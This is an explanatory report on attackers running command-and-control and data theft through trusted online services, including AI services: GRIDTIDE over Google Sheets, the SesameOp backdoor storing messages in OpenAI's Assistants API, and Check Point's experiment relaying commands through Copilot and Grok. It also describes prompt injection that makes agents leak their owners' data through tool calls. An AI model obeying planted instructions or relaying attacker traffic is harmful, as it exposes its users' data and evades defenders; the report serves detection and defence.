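# Trusted AI Services as Covert Channels for Malware and Hijacked Agents

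## How attackers hide traffic inside trusted services

Command and control (C2) is the communication by which an attacker sends orders to a compromised machine and receives the results. The attacker leaves a piece of malicious software, called an implant, running on that machine. Attackers often use the same path for exfiltration, which means moving data out of a system without its owner's permission. For well over a decade, they have run this traffic through legitimate online services that their victims already use, such as webmail, file storage and chat. AI services are the newest of these, and they are useful to attackers for many of the same reasons.

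An attacker needs the channel to do only a few things, but to do them reliably. It has to deliver commands to the implant. Firewalls normally refuse connections from outside, so the implant connects outwards at intervals to check for them. The channel also has to carry results back, which may be one line of text or several gigabytes of documents. Finally, it has to keep working once defenders start looking for it, which the oldest design does badly.

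In that design, the attacker rents a server, registers a domain name for it and writes the name into the implant. An analyst who obtains the implant can usually extract the name. Defenders elsewhere then block the name, or a court seizes it, and every implant that relied on it loses contact with the attacker. The server is therefore a kill switch, meaning a credential, account or server whose removal cuts the attacker's channel. Attackers do build in spares, and the American non-profit MITRE lists fallback channels in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' techniques. But a spare server is another unfamiliar address that few uninfected machines have any reason to contact.

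### Borrowed servers

A trusted service is a legitimate online service whose traffic organisations normally allow. An attacker can turn one into a C2 channel in a few steps. The attacker opens an account with, say, a file-storage company, puts the account's access key into the implant, and uploads an order to the account as a file. The implant logs in, fetches the file, carries out the order and uploads the output as another file, which the attacker collects later. The attacker and the implant never connect to each other, and the owner of the victim's network sees only a machine exchanging data with a well-known storage company.

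MITRE's *Web Service* (2020), the ATT&CK entry for two-way C2 over such services (T1102.002), lists more than fifty groups, campaigns and malware families that have used this technique. GLOOXMAIL, which analysts described in 2011, exchanged messages through Google's chat servers. CALENDAR used events in Google Calendar. LOWBALL, which the security company FireEye reported in 2015 in attacks on Hong Kong media outlets, used Dropbox. ComRAT received commands through Gmail's web interface. OilCheck read unsent drafts in a shared Microsoft mail account, so its commands were never sent as email. More recently, the GRIDTIDE espionage campaign carried commands through Google Sheets.

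Some attackers use the service for only part of their communication. In a dead drop resolver, the service holds only the current address of the attacker's own server, which the implant then contacts. In one-way communication, the implant receives commands through the service and returns results by another route or not at all.

Most of the advantages a trusted service gives attackers already exist for its honest users. The service has a good reputation, and companies that sell lists of malicious addresses cannot include Google Drive without disrupting their customers' work. It also encrypts its traffic with TLS, the standard encryption of the web, so the network's owner learns little beyond which service a machine contacted, unless the organisation decrypts its own traffic at a proxy. Egress control, the rules on what traffic may leave a machine or network and where it may go, often helps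 the attacker too. A company that runs on Microsoft's or Google's office software cannot block its provider, and MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2020) (T1567) notes that firewall rules permitting the traffic may already exist.

Putting a web service between the implant and the attacker's own servers can also keep those servers out of the implant's code, and lets the attacker change them at will, according to MITRE's *Web Service* (2017), the parent entry for C2 over web services (T1102). Recorded Future's *Threat Actors Leverage Internet Services to Enhance Data Theft* (2023), a survey by a threat-intelligence company, points out that investigators lose evidence too, because an attacker using someone else's service doesn't need the domain registrations and home-made encryption certificates that used to help analysts link one attack to another. Accounts that attackers register in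 advance are similarly hard to tie back to anyone, according to MITRE's *Acquire Infrastructure* (2020).

Using a trusted service also makes the attacker dependent on its provider. The implant has to carry a key or token, and anyone who captures the implant can report that key to the provider. The provider limits how often and how much an account can send, and its product may not do everything the attacker wants. An organisation that doesn't use the service can block it. The provider can also look inside its own systems, which network defenders cannot do, so Recorded Future argued that only providers can effectively stop the abuse.

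Platforms don't always shut down the accounts that attackers use. Operators of Vidar, a program that steals passwords and other data, published server addresses in profiles on Steam Community, a site for video-game players. When researchers complained, the platform decided that letting users share information in their profiles outweighed the need to act. Shutting down an account also helps only a little, because the attacker can replace it in an afternoon. Recorded Future tracked one espionage group, BlueBravo, as it moved from Notion to OneDrive, after earlier using Trello, Firebase and Dropbox.

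### Hiding the message and hiding the conversation

The theory predates these services. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how to run a program on private data without letting it pass anything to anyone except its caller. Closing the obvious routes is not enough, because a program that may send its user a bill can hide information in the bill. It can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, in a pattern that a second program can read by watching the load.

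Lampson used "covert" only for channels that were not designed to carry information at all, such as a machine's load. A file of commands for malware in a Dropbox account would not qualify, because Dropbox is designed to carry files. It is closer to Lampson's example of a bill altered to carry hidden information. The term now covers any path that carries information its owner did not intend it to carry, or that hides the fact of communication.

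The second half of that definition matters because encryption hides what a message says but not that it was sent. A defender who finds an encrypted stream to an unknown server cannot read it, but has good reason to investigate. Steganography hides a message inside ordinary-looking content so that nobody notices it. ATT&CK lists encrypted channels and obfuscation as separate techniques, and obfuscation includes both steganography and the impersonation of legitimate services.

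A trusted service partly hides an attacker's traffic from the owner of the victim's network, but the provider can still see the account, when it is used and what it contains. The RIFLESPINE malware, one of MITRE's examples, fetches its orders from an encrypted file on Google Drive. The encryption can keep Google from reading the orders, but Google can still see the account.

### How common it is

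Recorded Future's survey also has the most reliable count of how many malware families do this. The company examined more than 400 families, using data from 2021 and 2022, and found that 25% used a legitimate internet service somewhere in their infrastructure. The share was highest among programs that steal data, at 37%, compared with 15% for backdoors that give an attacker lasting remote access. Cloud storage was the most common kind of service, used by 43 families, followed by messaging apps, with 30.

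The headline figure covers several uses. Among the families that used a service, 47% used it for exfiltration and 27% to deliver further malware, with some doing both. Only 29% ran two-way C2 through it, or about 7% of all families in the sample. That 7% is the better comparison for an AI service that carries an attacker's orders and results.

Both numbers come from a sample that leans towards known threats, because most of the families came from Recorded Future's own malware-testing system. An implant that hid successfully would be missing from it. The analysts also left out ransomware and cryptocurrency miners, and they counted families, so an obscure tool counts as much as one on a million machines. A 2016 study by the security company Anomali gave a figure of 9%, but it counted individual samples, so the two studies can't be compared to show a trend.

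Nobody appears to have repeated the count since. Later evidence concerns particular groups. Recorded Future found that Russian state-sponsored groups relied more on Telegram and on the traffic-forwarding services Ngrok and Cloudflare in 2024. None of the survey's ten service categories was AI, so there is no baseline for AI services.

### Where AI services come in

The term "AI service" covers several products. A model API lets a program send text to a provider's AI model and get an answer back, and the program normally identifies itself with a key. A web assistant is a chat page that a person opens in a browser. Many assistants can fetch web pages, and some do so for visitors without an account.

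An agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as web requests, files and code execution. A tool call is its request to run one of these tools. Unlike file storage, agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text placed in material an AI system reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions. MITRE's *Indirect* covers cases where that text comes from a website or database and may be hidden from the user.

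MITRE tracks such attacks in a second catalogue, *ATLAS* (2020). Its July 2026 version has three C2 entries for AI services: one for model APIs, one for agents, added in January 2026, and one for web assistants, added that June. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines the grades given to entries: "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "Realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. The entries for agents and web assistants are graded Demonstrated. PromptRiskDB, a public mirror of the data, shows that only the model API entry is Realized. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, uses artifacts to connect attacks with countermeasures, but it lists none for any of the three entries.

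ATT&CK is starting to cover attacks that involve AI. Its exfiltration entry includes a campaign in which intruders had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, summarise the data they had collected, approved the summary and then sent the data out through Claude. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which maps incidents to ATT&CK, lists four variants of exfiltration over web services, none specific to AI: code repositories, cloud storage, text-sharing sites and webhooks (addresses that accept automatic messages). MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced new AI techniques in October. Rees's study guide to that release, *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, lists direct and indirect prompt injection among them, both as ways of getting a victim's system to run something.

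The title of MITRE ATLAS's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* can mislead defenders looking for information on traffic hidden inside trusted services. The entry covers stealing a model, or private information about its training data, by querying the model.

### Five roles for an AI service

A defender's options depend on the role the AI service plays. In the simplest case, the stored-message channel, one side leaves messages in the service's storage and the other collects them later, so the model itself may not be involved. The MITRE ATLAS technique *AI Service API* (AML.T0096) covers commands and results that travel inside the service's normal traffic. According to Zenity, a security company that contributes to ATLAS, the entry was based on SesameOp, a backdoor that stored its messages with OpenAI. Attackers use Dropbox in the same way, and in both cases the provider has an account it can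 close and logs it can search.

A relay fetches data from an attacker's server or sends data to it on an implant's behalf. The implant opens a web assistant and gives it a link to that server. The assistant fetches the page and returns the attacker's orders in its answer. The implant can also send stolen data out in the link or the prompt. This method requires the attacker to run a server, but the victim's network never contacts it. MITRE's *AI Service Web Interface* (AML.T0114) singles out assistants that fetch links for anonymous visitors, because the provider then has no key or account to revoke. Defenders have to look for other traces, such as an automated browser or the provider's record of what its assistant fetched.

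An implant can also get its next command from a model instead of a human operator. LAMEHUG used the model-hosting platform Hugging Face to query a Qwen model, which generated one-line Windows commands for collecting system information and documents. The implant ran the commands and sent the collected data to the attackers' own servers. MITRE lists LAMEHUG with the Dropbox and Gmail cases under two-way communication over web services, but the category fits poorly because the stolen data left by a separate route. Blocking LAMEHUG's access to the model would stop new commands but would not block that route.

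An attacker can imitate an AI service without using it, by making traffic to a private server look like calls to a model API. ATT&CK classes this as protocol or service impersonation (T1001.003). The AI provider never handles the traffic, so it can do nothing about it. The useful evidence is on the victim's side, starting with a destination that does not belong to the company being imitated. Attackers can also hide steganographic messages in harmless-looking AI-written text.

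An attacker can exfiltrate data through a hijacked agent without installing an implant. The attacker plants instructions in a web page or document, and the agent, after reading them, puts its owner's sensitive data into the input of a tool call that looks legitimate, such as sending an email or updating a customer record. Zenity worked with MITRE on the ATLAS entry for this technique, *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* (AML.T0086). Another MITRE entry, *AI Agent* (AML.T0108), covers the use of agents for C2, since an agent that can run commands and reach the internet already has the abilities of an implant. MITRE's detection advice for web services starts with looking for uncommon programs making unusual connections, which is of little use against an agent that the organisation installed on purpose and that makes similar requests all day.

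## GRIDTIDE: espionage commands carried through Google Sheets

In February 2026 Google shut down a spying operation that had been sending orders to its malware, GRIDTIDE, through Google Sheets. The spies left orders in a spreadsheet, and the malware left its results there. The case is a good baseline for judging AI services as covert channels because the victims were real, the spies were experienced, and Google has published an account of how it closed the channel.

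That account is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Exposing the Undercurrent* (2026), written with Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It attributes the campaign to UNC2814, a group Google has tracked since 2017 and suspects of links to China. "UNC" is Google's label for uncategorised groups. The company renamed this one DARK CASTLE in July 2026, and Reuters' *Google Disrupts Chinese Group That Hacked At Least 53 Entities* (2026) gives a third name, Gallium. Google saw no overlap with Salt Typhoon, the better-known Chinese campaign against phone companies. A Chinese embassy spokesperson told Reuters that China opposes hacking and rejects attempts to use the issue to smear it.

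By 18 February Google had confirmed 53 victims in 42 countries and suspected infections in at least 20 more. Most of the targets were telecommunications companies, and the rest included government bodies. Google doesn't know how the group got in this time, but in earlier operations the group broke in through web servers and devices at the edge of a network, such as routers. Once inside, the group moved between machines using an account meant for software, and relied largely on tools that were already installed.

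### How the spreadsheet worked

GRIDTIDE can run commands on an infected machine and copy files in either direction. Each implant carries the login details of a Google service account, an account for a program instead of a person. The attackers encrypted those details and kept the decryption key in a separate file on the victim's machine, so an analyst who recovered only the malware would not learn which account it used.

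When it starts, the implant logs in, clears the sheet and writes a description of its host machine, including the user's name, the operating system and the time zone. It then checks one part of the sheet for a command. It carries out any command it finds, replaces the command with a note of success or failure, and writes any output to another part of the sheet. It transfers larger files in small pieces. If no commands come for a while, the implant checks less often, which Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks is meant to reduce noise while the operators are away.

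All of this is ordinary use of the Sheets API, the interface through which programs read and edit spreadsheets. Many legitimate programs log in with a service account, clear a range of cells and fill it again. Google had no bug to fix, because the attackers relied on the product working as designed. *A built-in Google Workspace feature became a Chinese espionage group's favourite exfiltration* (Constantin, 2026) describes how another China-linked group, UNC6508, put backdoors on servers at American and Canadian medical and military research institutions, then stole email through a feature of Workspace, Google's office suite.

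Google Threat Intelligence Group points out that the attackers could easily have used another company's online spreadsheet instead of Google Sheets. They needed a service that stores text under an account and lets a program read and change it. Some AI providers also store files and conversations for their customers, though state hackers do not seem to have used this storage much yet. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) describes them hosting C2 on services that companies already trust, but its examples are cloud platforms, developer tunnels, public blockchains and text-sharing sites.

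The group also installed SoftEther, a legitimate VPN program, which opened an encrypted connection from the victim's network to a server the group controlled. Blocking Google Sheets would have left this second connection open. Settings in SoftEther suggest that the group had been using the same infrastructure since July 2018.

### What the spies took

Mandiant found GRIDTIDE on a machine that held people's full names, phone numbers, dates and places of birth, and voter and national ID numbers. According to *Google disrupts China-linked cyber espionage on telecoms* (Mitchell, 2026), the group sought similar data in several of the confirmed intrusions.

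Google Threat Intelligence Group "did not directly observe" the theft of sensitive data during the campaign, but expects that it occurred. It bases this on earlier Chinese intrusions into phone companies, in which spies stole call records and unencrypted text messages and abused lawful wiretap systems. Reuters was less cautious, writing that the hackers used Google Sheets for their "data theft operations". IMDA's *UNC2814 “GRIDTIDE” Cyber-Espionage Campaign Against Global Telecoms*, an advisory from Singapore's telecoms regulator, stayed closer to Google's account and told operators that investigators had observed no exfiltration.

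The lack of observed theft is weak evidence that none took place. GRIDTIDE could send files, and it wiped its spreadsheet at the start of each session, so investigators might find little from earlier sessions. Google has not said whether it could recover the deleted contents. The group could also have sent data through its VPN connection, which would have left no record in the spreadsheet.

### How Mandiant noticed

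The first published lead was an alert about a customer's Linux server. It came from Google Security Operations, a product that collects and searches security records, which Mandiant uses to monitor customers' machines. A program in a folder for temporary files had opened a command shell with full administrator rights and looked up which user it was running as. Intruders often do this to check that they have gained control. Mandiant's analysts confirmed that the program was malicious and told the customer.

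The program took its name from an old tool for Debian, but the server ran CentOS, which belongs to a different family of Linux systems, so the disguise didn't suit the machine. The attackers had hidden their network traffic well by using Google Sheets, but they behaved like ordinary intruders on the server itself.

Google advises other defenders to look on the machine for configuration files that appear in folders meant for system programs, and for programs with very short names that start from a temporary folder and open a command shell. On the network, it advises them to look for any program other than a web browser that uses the Sheets API the way GRIDTIDE did.

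Searching network traffic for GRIDTIDE is difficult because, without decrypted traffic or records from the machine, a defender sees only that a server contacted the Sheets API. That may be enough to raise suspicion about a server that holds subscriber records, which has little reason to edit spreadsheets, but a company whose own scripts fill in spreadsheets every night will get false alarms. Defenders need to know which of their servers have a reason to use Sheets, and IMDA advises them to restrict access to cloud APIs accordingly. It also recommends decrypting traffic where feasible and watching for servers that read and write spreadsheets heavily or open new VPN-like connections.

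Google also published a long list of the group's domains and addresses. *CISA mixup of IOC domains*, a post by the network-forensics company Netresec, found a surprisingly large overlap between this list and a May 2025 list about Russian military intelligence from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. One domain on CISA's list seems never to have existed, and it differs by a single letter from a domain that appears repeatedly on Google's. Many domains on Google's list belong to services that give free subdomains to anyone, which may account for some of the overlap. A match with the list is a good reason to examine a machine, but it is poor evidence of who broke into it.

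### The takedown

In the week before it published its report, Google terminated every Google Cloud project that the group controlled. A Cloud project is the container in which a customer creates service accounts and switches on access to products such as the Sheets API. Terminating the projects made the login details inside the implants useless. This cut off the attackers' access to machines through GRIDTIDE, and Google did not need to reach the infected machines to do it.

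Google also disabled the attackers' accounts and revoked their access to the spreadsheets, so they could no longer leave commands or collect waiting results. This overlaps with the first measure, but attackers who keep a working account may be able to use it to set up a new project.

These measures affected only what ran on Google's platform. Google and partners it has not named also disabled all of the group's own infrastructure that they knew of and sinkholed its current and old domains. Sinkholing points a domain at a server that defenders control. When malware tries to contact its operators, it reaches that server instead, and the defenders can see which networks are still trying to connect. Old domains are worth including because a forgotten implant may still be connecting to one of them.

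The malware was still on the victims' machines, along with whatever weakness had let the group in. Google could not fix either remotely, so it sent each confirmed victim a formal notification and offered support. It also released its indicators and detection rules, which help organisations that Google suspected had been attacked but could not confirm, and make it riskier for the group to reuse its old tools.

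### How long Google missed it

The earliest known deployment of GRIDTIDE dates from late 2025, according to Mitchell, so the Google Sheets channel is known to have operated for only a few months. Google began tracking the Chinese group behind it in 2017, and Google's list of indicators covers infrastructure in use since at least 2023, but neither date shows that the group was using Sheets that early. Researchers expected earlier cases to come to light as more organisations searched their systems. Google has not said how many of the 53 victims had GRIDTIDE on their machines, rather than another tool.

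A few months is still an uncomfortably long time. Google held the accounts and the spreadsheets, and some of its staff had followed this group for almost nine years. It was far better placed than any victim to notice a service account that wiped a sheet and then checked it repeatedly from inside a phone company. Yet the only detection Google has described began on a customer's server. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that Mandiant's investigation "accelerated" its understanding of the campaign, so it may have had earlier clues that it hasn't published. On the public evidence, Google found the channel because someone found the implant first. The channel was probably hard to spot because so much legitimate software uses spreadsheets in a similar way.

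Once Google knew what to look for, it could cut off every known GRIDTIDE implant, in any country, by closing accounts on its own system, whereas a victim that blocked Google Sheets would have protected only its own network. It is hard to say how quickly Google acted, because it hasn't published the date of Mandiant's alert. The response can't have taken longer than the channel's whole known life, which was a matter of months from first deployment to shutdown.

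This supports part of Recorded Future's argument that only providers can effectively stop the abuse of their services. Google stopped this channel, but the first step was an alert about a strange program on a Linux server. Google also had the rare advantage of owning the product that raised the alert, the firm that investigated it, and Google Sheets itself. An AI company without a security business would probably have to wait for an outsider to report the key or account an attacker was using.

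### Whether the group has returned

Google expected UNC2814 to "work hard to re-establish" its global reach, but thought intrusions on this scale would take years to rebuild. No public report since then describes a new GRIDTIDE network. Malpedia, a malware catalogue, lists only two publications for the group: the February report and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026), which announced the group's new name.

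The lack of further reports is mildly encouraging at best. GRIDTIDE had been running for months before anyone outside the group described it, and a successor could be running unreported now. Another security company might also report the group under a different name, and Google warns that companies' names for hacking groups rarely match exactly.

UNC2814 appears in one later report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Published in May 2026, it said the group had "recently" been using Gemini, Google's AI model. The group told the model to act as a security expert and help find weaknesses in devices such as TP-Link routers. It was using Gemini for research and not to carry commands. Google gave no date for this activity, so it may have happened before the takedown. If it came afterwards, the group was still looking for ways into the kind of equipment it has broken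 into before.

UNC5976, a Russian espionage group, used Google cloud projects to steal login tokens from people it had tricked into signing in. When Google closed some of those projects, the group quickly created at least a dozen new domains and later began to move some of its hosting away from Google, according to SecurityBrief UK. UNC2814 could likewise move its spreadsheets to another provider. Google would then have no account to close, and the new provider might not know about the group until somebody found another implant.

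## SesameOp: a backdoor that stored its messages with OpenAI

In July 2025, seven months before Google shut down GRIDTIDE, Microsoft found attackers using OpenAI in much the same way. Their backdoor, which Microsoft named SesameOp, fetched commands from an OpenAI account and stored its results there. Microsoft published its analysis on 3 November 2025. SesameOp is the clearest confirmed case of an AI service carrying C2 traffic, although neither the attackers nor the implant ever queried a model.

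### How Microsoft found it

Microsoft's Detection and Response Team was investigating an intrusion that had already lasted several months. The attackers had planted web shells inside the victim's network. A web shell is a small program on a web server that runs whatever commands it receives. Other malicious processes passed commands to these shells. The attackers hid those processes inside utilities for Visual Studio, Microsoft's software for programmers, by making the utilities load malicious libraries.

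The team then searched other Visual Studio utilities for libraries that didn't belong there. It found more files that could connect the web shells to outside systems, including SesameOp. As with GRIDTIDE, investigators found the implant before the channel. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has described any earlier warning from the traffic.

### What the Assistants API stored

The Assistants API was an OpenAI product for building chatbots. It kept the history of each conversation on OpenAI's servers, whereas a developer using a plain model API has to store the history and resend it with every question.

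A developer's program could create several kinds of object there. An assistant was a saved description of a chatbot, including its instructions, tools and model. A thread was "a collection of messages stored server-side", according to OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide*. A vector store was a searchable collection of documents for the chatbot to consult. To get an answer, the program had to start a run, in which the model read the thread and replied.

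Customers could skip that last step and use the Assistants API as online storage. One program could write a message to a thread, and another program with the same key could read it, without involving a model.

### How orders and results moved

SesameOp contained a key to an OpenAI account. When it started, it looked in the account for a vector store named after the infected machine, and created one if there was none. The attackers could therefore see which machines had checked in.

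The implant then downloaded the account's list of assistants. The attackers used these as notices rather than working chatbots, and each one held a short label and a pointer to a message in a thread. One label meant that the implant should wait for the time given in the message. Another meant that an order was ready, so the implant fetched the message, deleted both the message and the notice, decrypted the order and ran it on the victim's machine. It then compressed and encrypted the output, posted it as a new message, and created another notice so that the attackers would know to collect the message.

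Microsoft describes OpenAI's role as a "storage or relay mechanism". "Storage" is more accurate, because OpenAI's servers never contacted a server belonging to the attackers.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Assistants API Exploited in 'SesameOp' Backdoor*, an OpenAI spokesperson played down the role of AI, saying that the case "shows how any web service could be abused in this way". That is true of any service that lets programs store text, as GRIDTIDE's use of Google Sheets showed, though OpenAI also has an obvious interest in saying so.

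Microsoft doesn't explain why the attackers chose OpenAI over another service. A likely reason is that programs on company networks now contact AI services all the time, and few defenders have years of experience telling which ones should. The processes in this intrusion also hid inside programmers' tools, where a connection to an AI company looks natural.

### Why content filters had little to judge

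Two lines of evidence indicate that no model took part. Microsoft analysed the backdoor's code and found that it did not use OpenAI's features for running models, even though its file name refers to an "OpenAI agent". The review of the attackers' account found no interaction with OpenAI's models or services "beyond limited API calls", and OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine it had no evidence that anyone had used its models. The code is the stronger evidence because it limits what any copy of this implant could do, while the review can cover only the account that OpenAI identified.

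AI companies put much of their effort against misuse into training models to refuse harmful requests and running classifiers, which are programs that flag suspicious prompts and answers. SesameOp made no request that a model could refuse and received no answer that a classifier could check, so a safer model would have made no difference.

A filter that also scanned stored messages would have found only encrypted text, which would not have shown what the attackers were doing. The encrypted text would still have been a little suspicious, because an honest customer of a product for building chatbots has little reason to store text there that the model can't decrypt and use.

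Malware that asks a model for commands is more exposed than SesameOp, whose operators wrote their own commands and used OpenAI only to store them. LAMEHUG had to send Qwen requests in words the model could understand, so whoever ran the model could in principle read them, and the model could have refused them. LAMEHUG's operators also depended on the quality of the answers. To counter abuse like SesameOp's, OpenAI has to notice unusual use and close accounts when someone reports them, as Dropbox or Google would.

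OpenAI could have noticed some unusual activity in the account. An ordinary customer would set up a few assistants and run each of them many times. SesameOp created a new assistant for every result, deleted one for every order it collected, and never ran any. It also left the names of infected machines unencrypted in the account, so OpenAI could probably have counted the machines. OpenAI hasn't said whether it looks for such patterns. A rule that flagged every account with idle assistants would also catch abandoned projects and developers' tests. Call volume would not have helped either, because the account made only "limited" calls.

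The victim had different evidence, because its own machines could record which program was contacting OpenAI and on which days. If the victim routed web traffic through a proxy, the proxy's logs may also have recorded the connections, because SesameOp used the machine's normal proxy settings unless the attackers had specified another proxy.

If the victim had an OpenAI account, SesameOp's calls probably would not have appeared in that account's usage records or on its bill. MITRE's definition of the technique mentions attackers using AI infrastructure that already exists on the victim's system, but SesameOp came with its own key. The account behind that key had hardly been used for anything else, which suggests that the attackers opened it for this purpose rather than stole it from a busy customer.

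### What Microsoft told defenders to look for

Microsoft published a search that customers of Defender XDR, its security-monitoring product, can run on their own records. It finds every program that has connected to OpenAI's API and counts each program's connections, the days on which they occurred and the machines involved.

The search is designed for defenders who can't read the traffic or treat OpenAI as a hostile destination. They can still check whether a particular program has a legitimate reason to contact OpenAI. A coding assistant installed for the company's developers should appear on many machines, but an unfamiliar program that contacts OpenAI from a single machine, day after day, needs an explanation.

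The number of days matters because an implant that mostly waits may make few connections in total. SesameOp had to keep checking for orders, so it left a pattern over time that a defender could find. Sherrod DeGrippo, host of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, said in the episode *Open SesameOp* (2026) that the traffic looks like normal API use and not like traditional C2, in which an implant keeps calling the attacker's server. This is true of the traffic's destination but not of the repeated calls.

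Someone who knows the network still has to interpret the results, because a company's own customer-service chatbot might also run on one server and call OpenAI every day. The search also groups programs by file name, so it counts a malicious program with a familiar name together with the real one. This is a serious limitation here because the attackers used developers' tools as cover. *SesameOp malware uses OpenAI API for covert command and control* (2025), by the security company Field Effect, mentions a fake Visual Studio debugger among them. A defender who saw that name in the results might well ignore it. The next step is to check where the program is stored and which libraries it loads, which is how Microsoft's team found SesameOp.

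Microsoft's other recommendations are mostly general, such as reviewing firewall logs and turning on protections in its own products. It also advises using firewalls to block communication with C2 servers. That is hard when the server belongs to OpenAI, unless the organisation can do without OpenAI on the machines it is protecting. Many organisations can, at least on servers that don't need AI.

The *Analytics Story* from Splunk, a company that makes software for searching security records, likewise relies mainly on traces left on the infected machine. Five of its six detection rules for SesameOp cover signs such as programs created in or started from unusual folders, or tampering with the way a program loads its libraries. The sixth flags machines that look up the address of an AI platform. On its own, that rule would raise many alerts in a company whose staff use AI.

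### One key and one account

Microsoft gave its findings to OpenAI, and the two companies investigated together. OpenAI then disabled one API key and its account, which it believed the attackers had used. Any implant that carried the key could no longer use it to exchange messages through OpenAI.

The published accounts suggest that OpenAI, unlike Google, relied on a tip from another company and learned of SesameOp only after that company had analyzed the malware.

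As with GRIDTIDE, closing the account didn't remove anything from the victim's network. Besides SesameOp, Microsoft found other files that could have connected the web shells to the outside. Attackers who still had another way in could also have installed a new copy with a new key, though Microsoft hasn't said whether they tried.

Microsoft says that the threat misused features that worked as intended, rather than exploiting a vulnerability or misconfiguration, so OpenAI had no flaw to repair. DeGrippo went further on the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast and called it "essentially policy compliant". That can only be true in the technical sense that any paying customer could make the same calls. Later in the episode she described such behaviour as "policy breaking", which is surely right about running a backdoor from an OpenAI account. OpenAI could stop this customer, but stopping the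 method would have meant removing storage that honest customers used.

### What neither company has published

Microsoft didn't name the victim or the attackers. It said only that the attackers aimed to stay in the network for a long time, for "espionage-type purposes". It also didn't say how they got in, how many machines ran SesameOp or how much data left through OpenAI. The intrusion lasted for months, but the channel may have been used for only part of that time. Neither company has given the date OpenAI closed the account.

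The amount of data may be impossible to establish. SesameOp contained the key needed to decrypt its orders, so investigators could have read any that survived. It encrypted its results with a public key, so reading them would require the matching private key, which the attackers may have kept to themselves. The phrase "limited API calls" suggests light use, though Microsoft gives no figure. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the attacker had "attempted" to misuse the API, which understates the use of a working backdoor in a real intrusion.

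The evidence also comes from a single intrusion, which proves that attackers have used an AI service in this way but is very little evidence of how often they do it. Field Effect called the intrusion a campaign, which usually implies a series of attacks. Microsoft researcher Anna Seitz began to use the same word on the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, then corrected herself to "incident".

### After the Assistants API

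OpenAI shut down the Assistants API on 26 August 2026, as planned. In *Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown* (2026), a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum that began the next day, a developer reported that every attempt to fetch an assistant failed with a "not found" error. Any surviving copy of SesameOp would get the same error when it tried to fetch its commands, even with a working API key.

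OpenAI announced in March 2025 that it would retire the Assistants API in 2026, according to *Deprecations*, the company's list of discontinued products. Microsoft found SesameOp four months later, so the shutdown was not a response to the backdoor. OpenAI told developers in *Assistants API beta deprecation* (2025) that it was retiring the API because the newer Responses API could now do everything the old one did.

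The replacements also store what customers write. Conversations, which replaced threads, can hold messages, records of tool calls and other data. OpenAI tells developers that they can keep using a conversation "across sessions, devices, or jobs". It normally keeps a response for 30 days, but according to its table of retention periods, it keeps conversations, vector stores and uploaded files until the customer deletes them. A program can still add messages to a conversation before any model is involved, as an example in OpenAI's migration guide shows.

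One kind of storage has become harder to misuse. SesameOp could create and delete assistants by itself, but saved prompts, their direct replacement, had to be created by a person on OpenAI's website. OpenAI scheduled saved prompts for retirement too, on 30 November 2026.

Seitz expected other attackers to copy SesameOp. They would have to rewrite the part that used assistants as notices, but OpenAI's newer products could still hold the messages. Microsoft's search should detect the connections whichever product is used, because it matches the address of OpenAI's API. The search also covers the regional addresses that OpenAI now offers in places such as Europe and Japan.

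## The Check Point experiment: Copilot and Grok as relays

OpenAI could shut down SesameOp's channel because the implant carried a key to an OpenAI account. *AI in the Middle* (Check Point Research, 17 February 2026) describes a channel that needs neither a key nor an account. In the experiment, the security company's researchers had a test program exchange data with their own server through two web assistants, Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok. The assistants relayed the data by contacting the server themselves, whereas OpenAI had only stored SesameOp's messages.

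### How the data moved

The researchers set up a website that posed as a fan club for Siamese cats. Their test program collected basic information about the Windows machine it was running on, opened the assistant's public web page in the background and asked for a summary of a page on the cat site. The link in the request contained this information, so the assistant sent it to the researchers' server when it fetched the page. The page contained a command, which the assistant included in its answer. The program read the answer and ran the command, which opened the Windows calculator. The assistants' content safeguards did not stop the exchange.

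In a real attack, the owner of the victim's network would see a machine visiting Copilot or Grok. The company hosting the attacker's website would see a visit from Microsoft or xAI, with no sign of the infected machine. Only the AI provider could easily connect the two visits, because it handles both.

The experiment moved very little data. An implant that must fit its results into web links can report a machine's name or a short list of files, but it would struggle to send gigabytes of documents. Check Point Research gave no figures for the channel's speed or for how often the assistants relayed commands correctly.

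### Two conditions and the kill switch

The researchers needed an assistant that worked without an account or API key. It also had to fetch any website they chose, send data to that site and include the site's content in its answer. They named Copilot and Grok as meeting both requirements but didn't list any assistants that failed, so the experiment doesn't show how common it was for assistants to meet both.

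Anonymous use prevents the provider from cutting off access the way Google and OpenAI did against GRIDTIDE and SesameOp. Check Point Research points out that the provider has no key to revoke and may have no account to block. The Hacker News (2026) fairly concluded that the technique makes those two measures "useless", but the provider has another option.

That option comes from the second condition. The assistant has to contact the attacker's server, and the implant has to tell it which server to contact. An analyst who captures the implant can probably recover the server's name and report it to the provider, which can then refuse to fetch anything from that server. This would cut off every implant that relied on that server through that assistant. The victim can't do this by blocking the server on its own network, because its machines never contact the server directly. The attacker could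 prepare spare websites or switch to another assistant.

Requiring an account would also restore the older kill switch, which was to revoke the malware's credentials. *RatGPT* (Beckerich, Plein and Coronado, 2023) describes an earlier program that passed commands and results through ChatGPT using plugins, add-ons that connected ChatGPT to other services. The program carried access tokens for ChatGPT, so OpenAI could have cut it off by revoking them. Check Point's main advance was to do without those credentials.

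Requiring an account would still be only a modest obstacle, because attackers can open new ones. It would also do little when the account belongs to the victim. *CoSnitch* (2026), from the security company Varonis, describes a separate Copilot flaw that let an attacker extract a signed-in user's data through the assistant's web fetching after the user clicked a link. Closing that user's account would lock out the victim and leave the attacker free to try someone else.

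### What Microsoft and xAI changed

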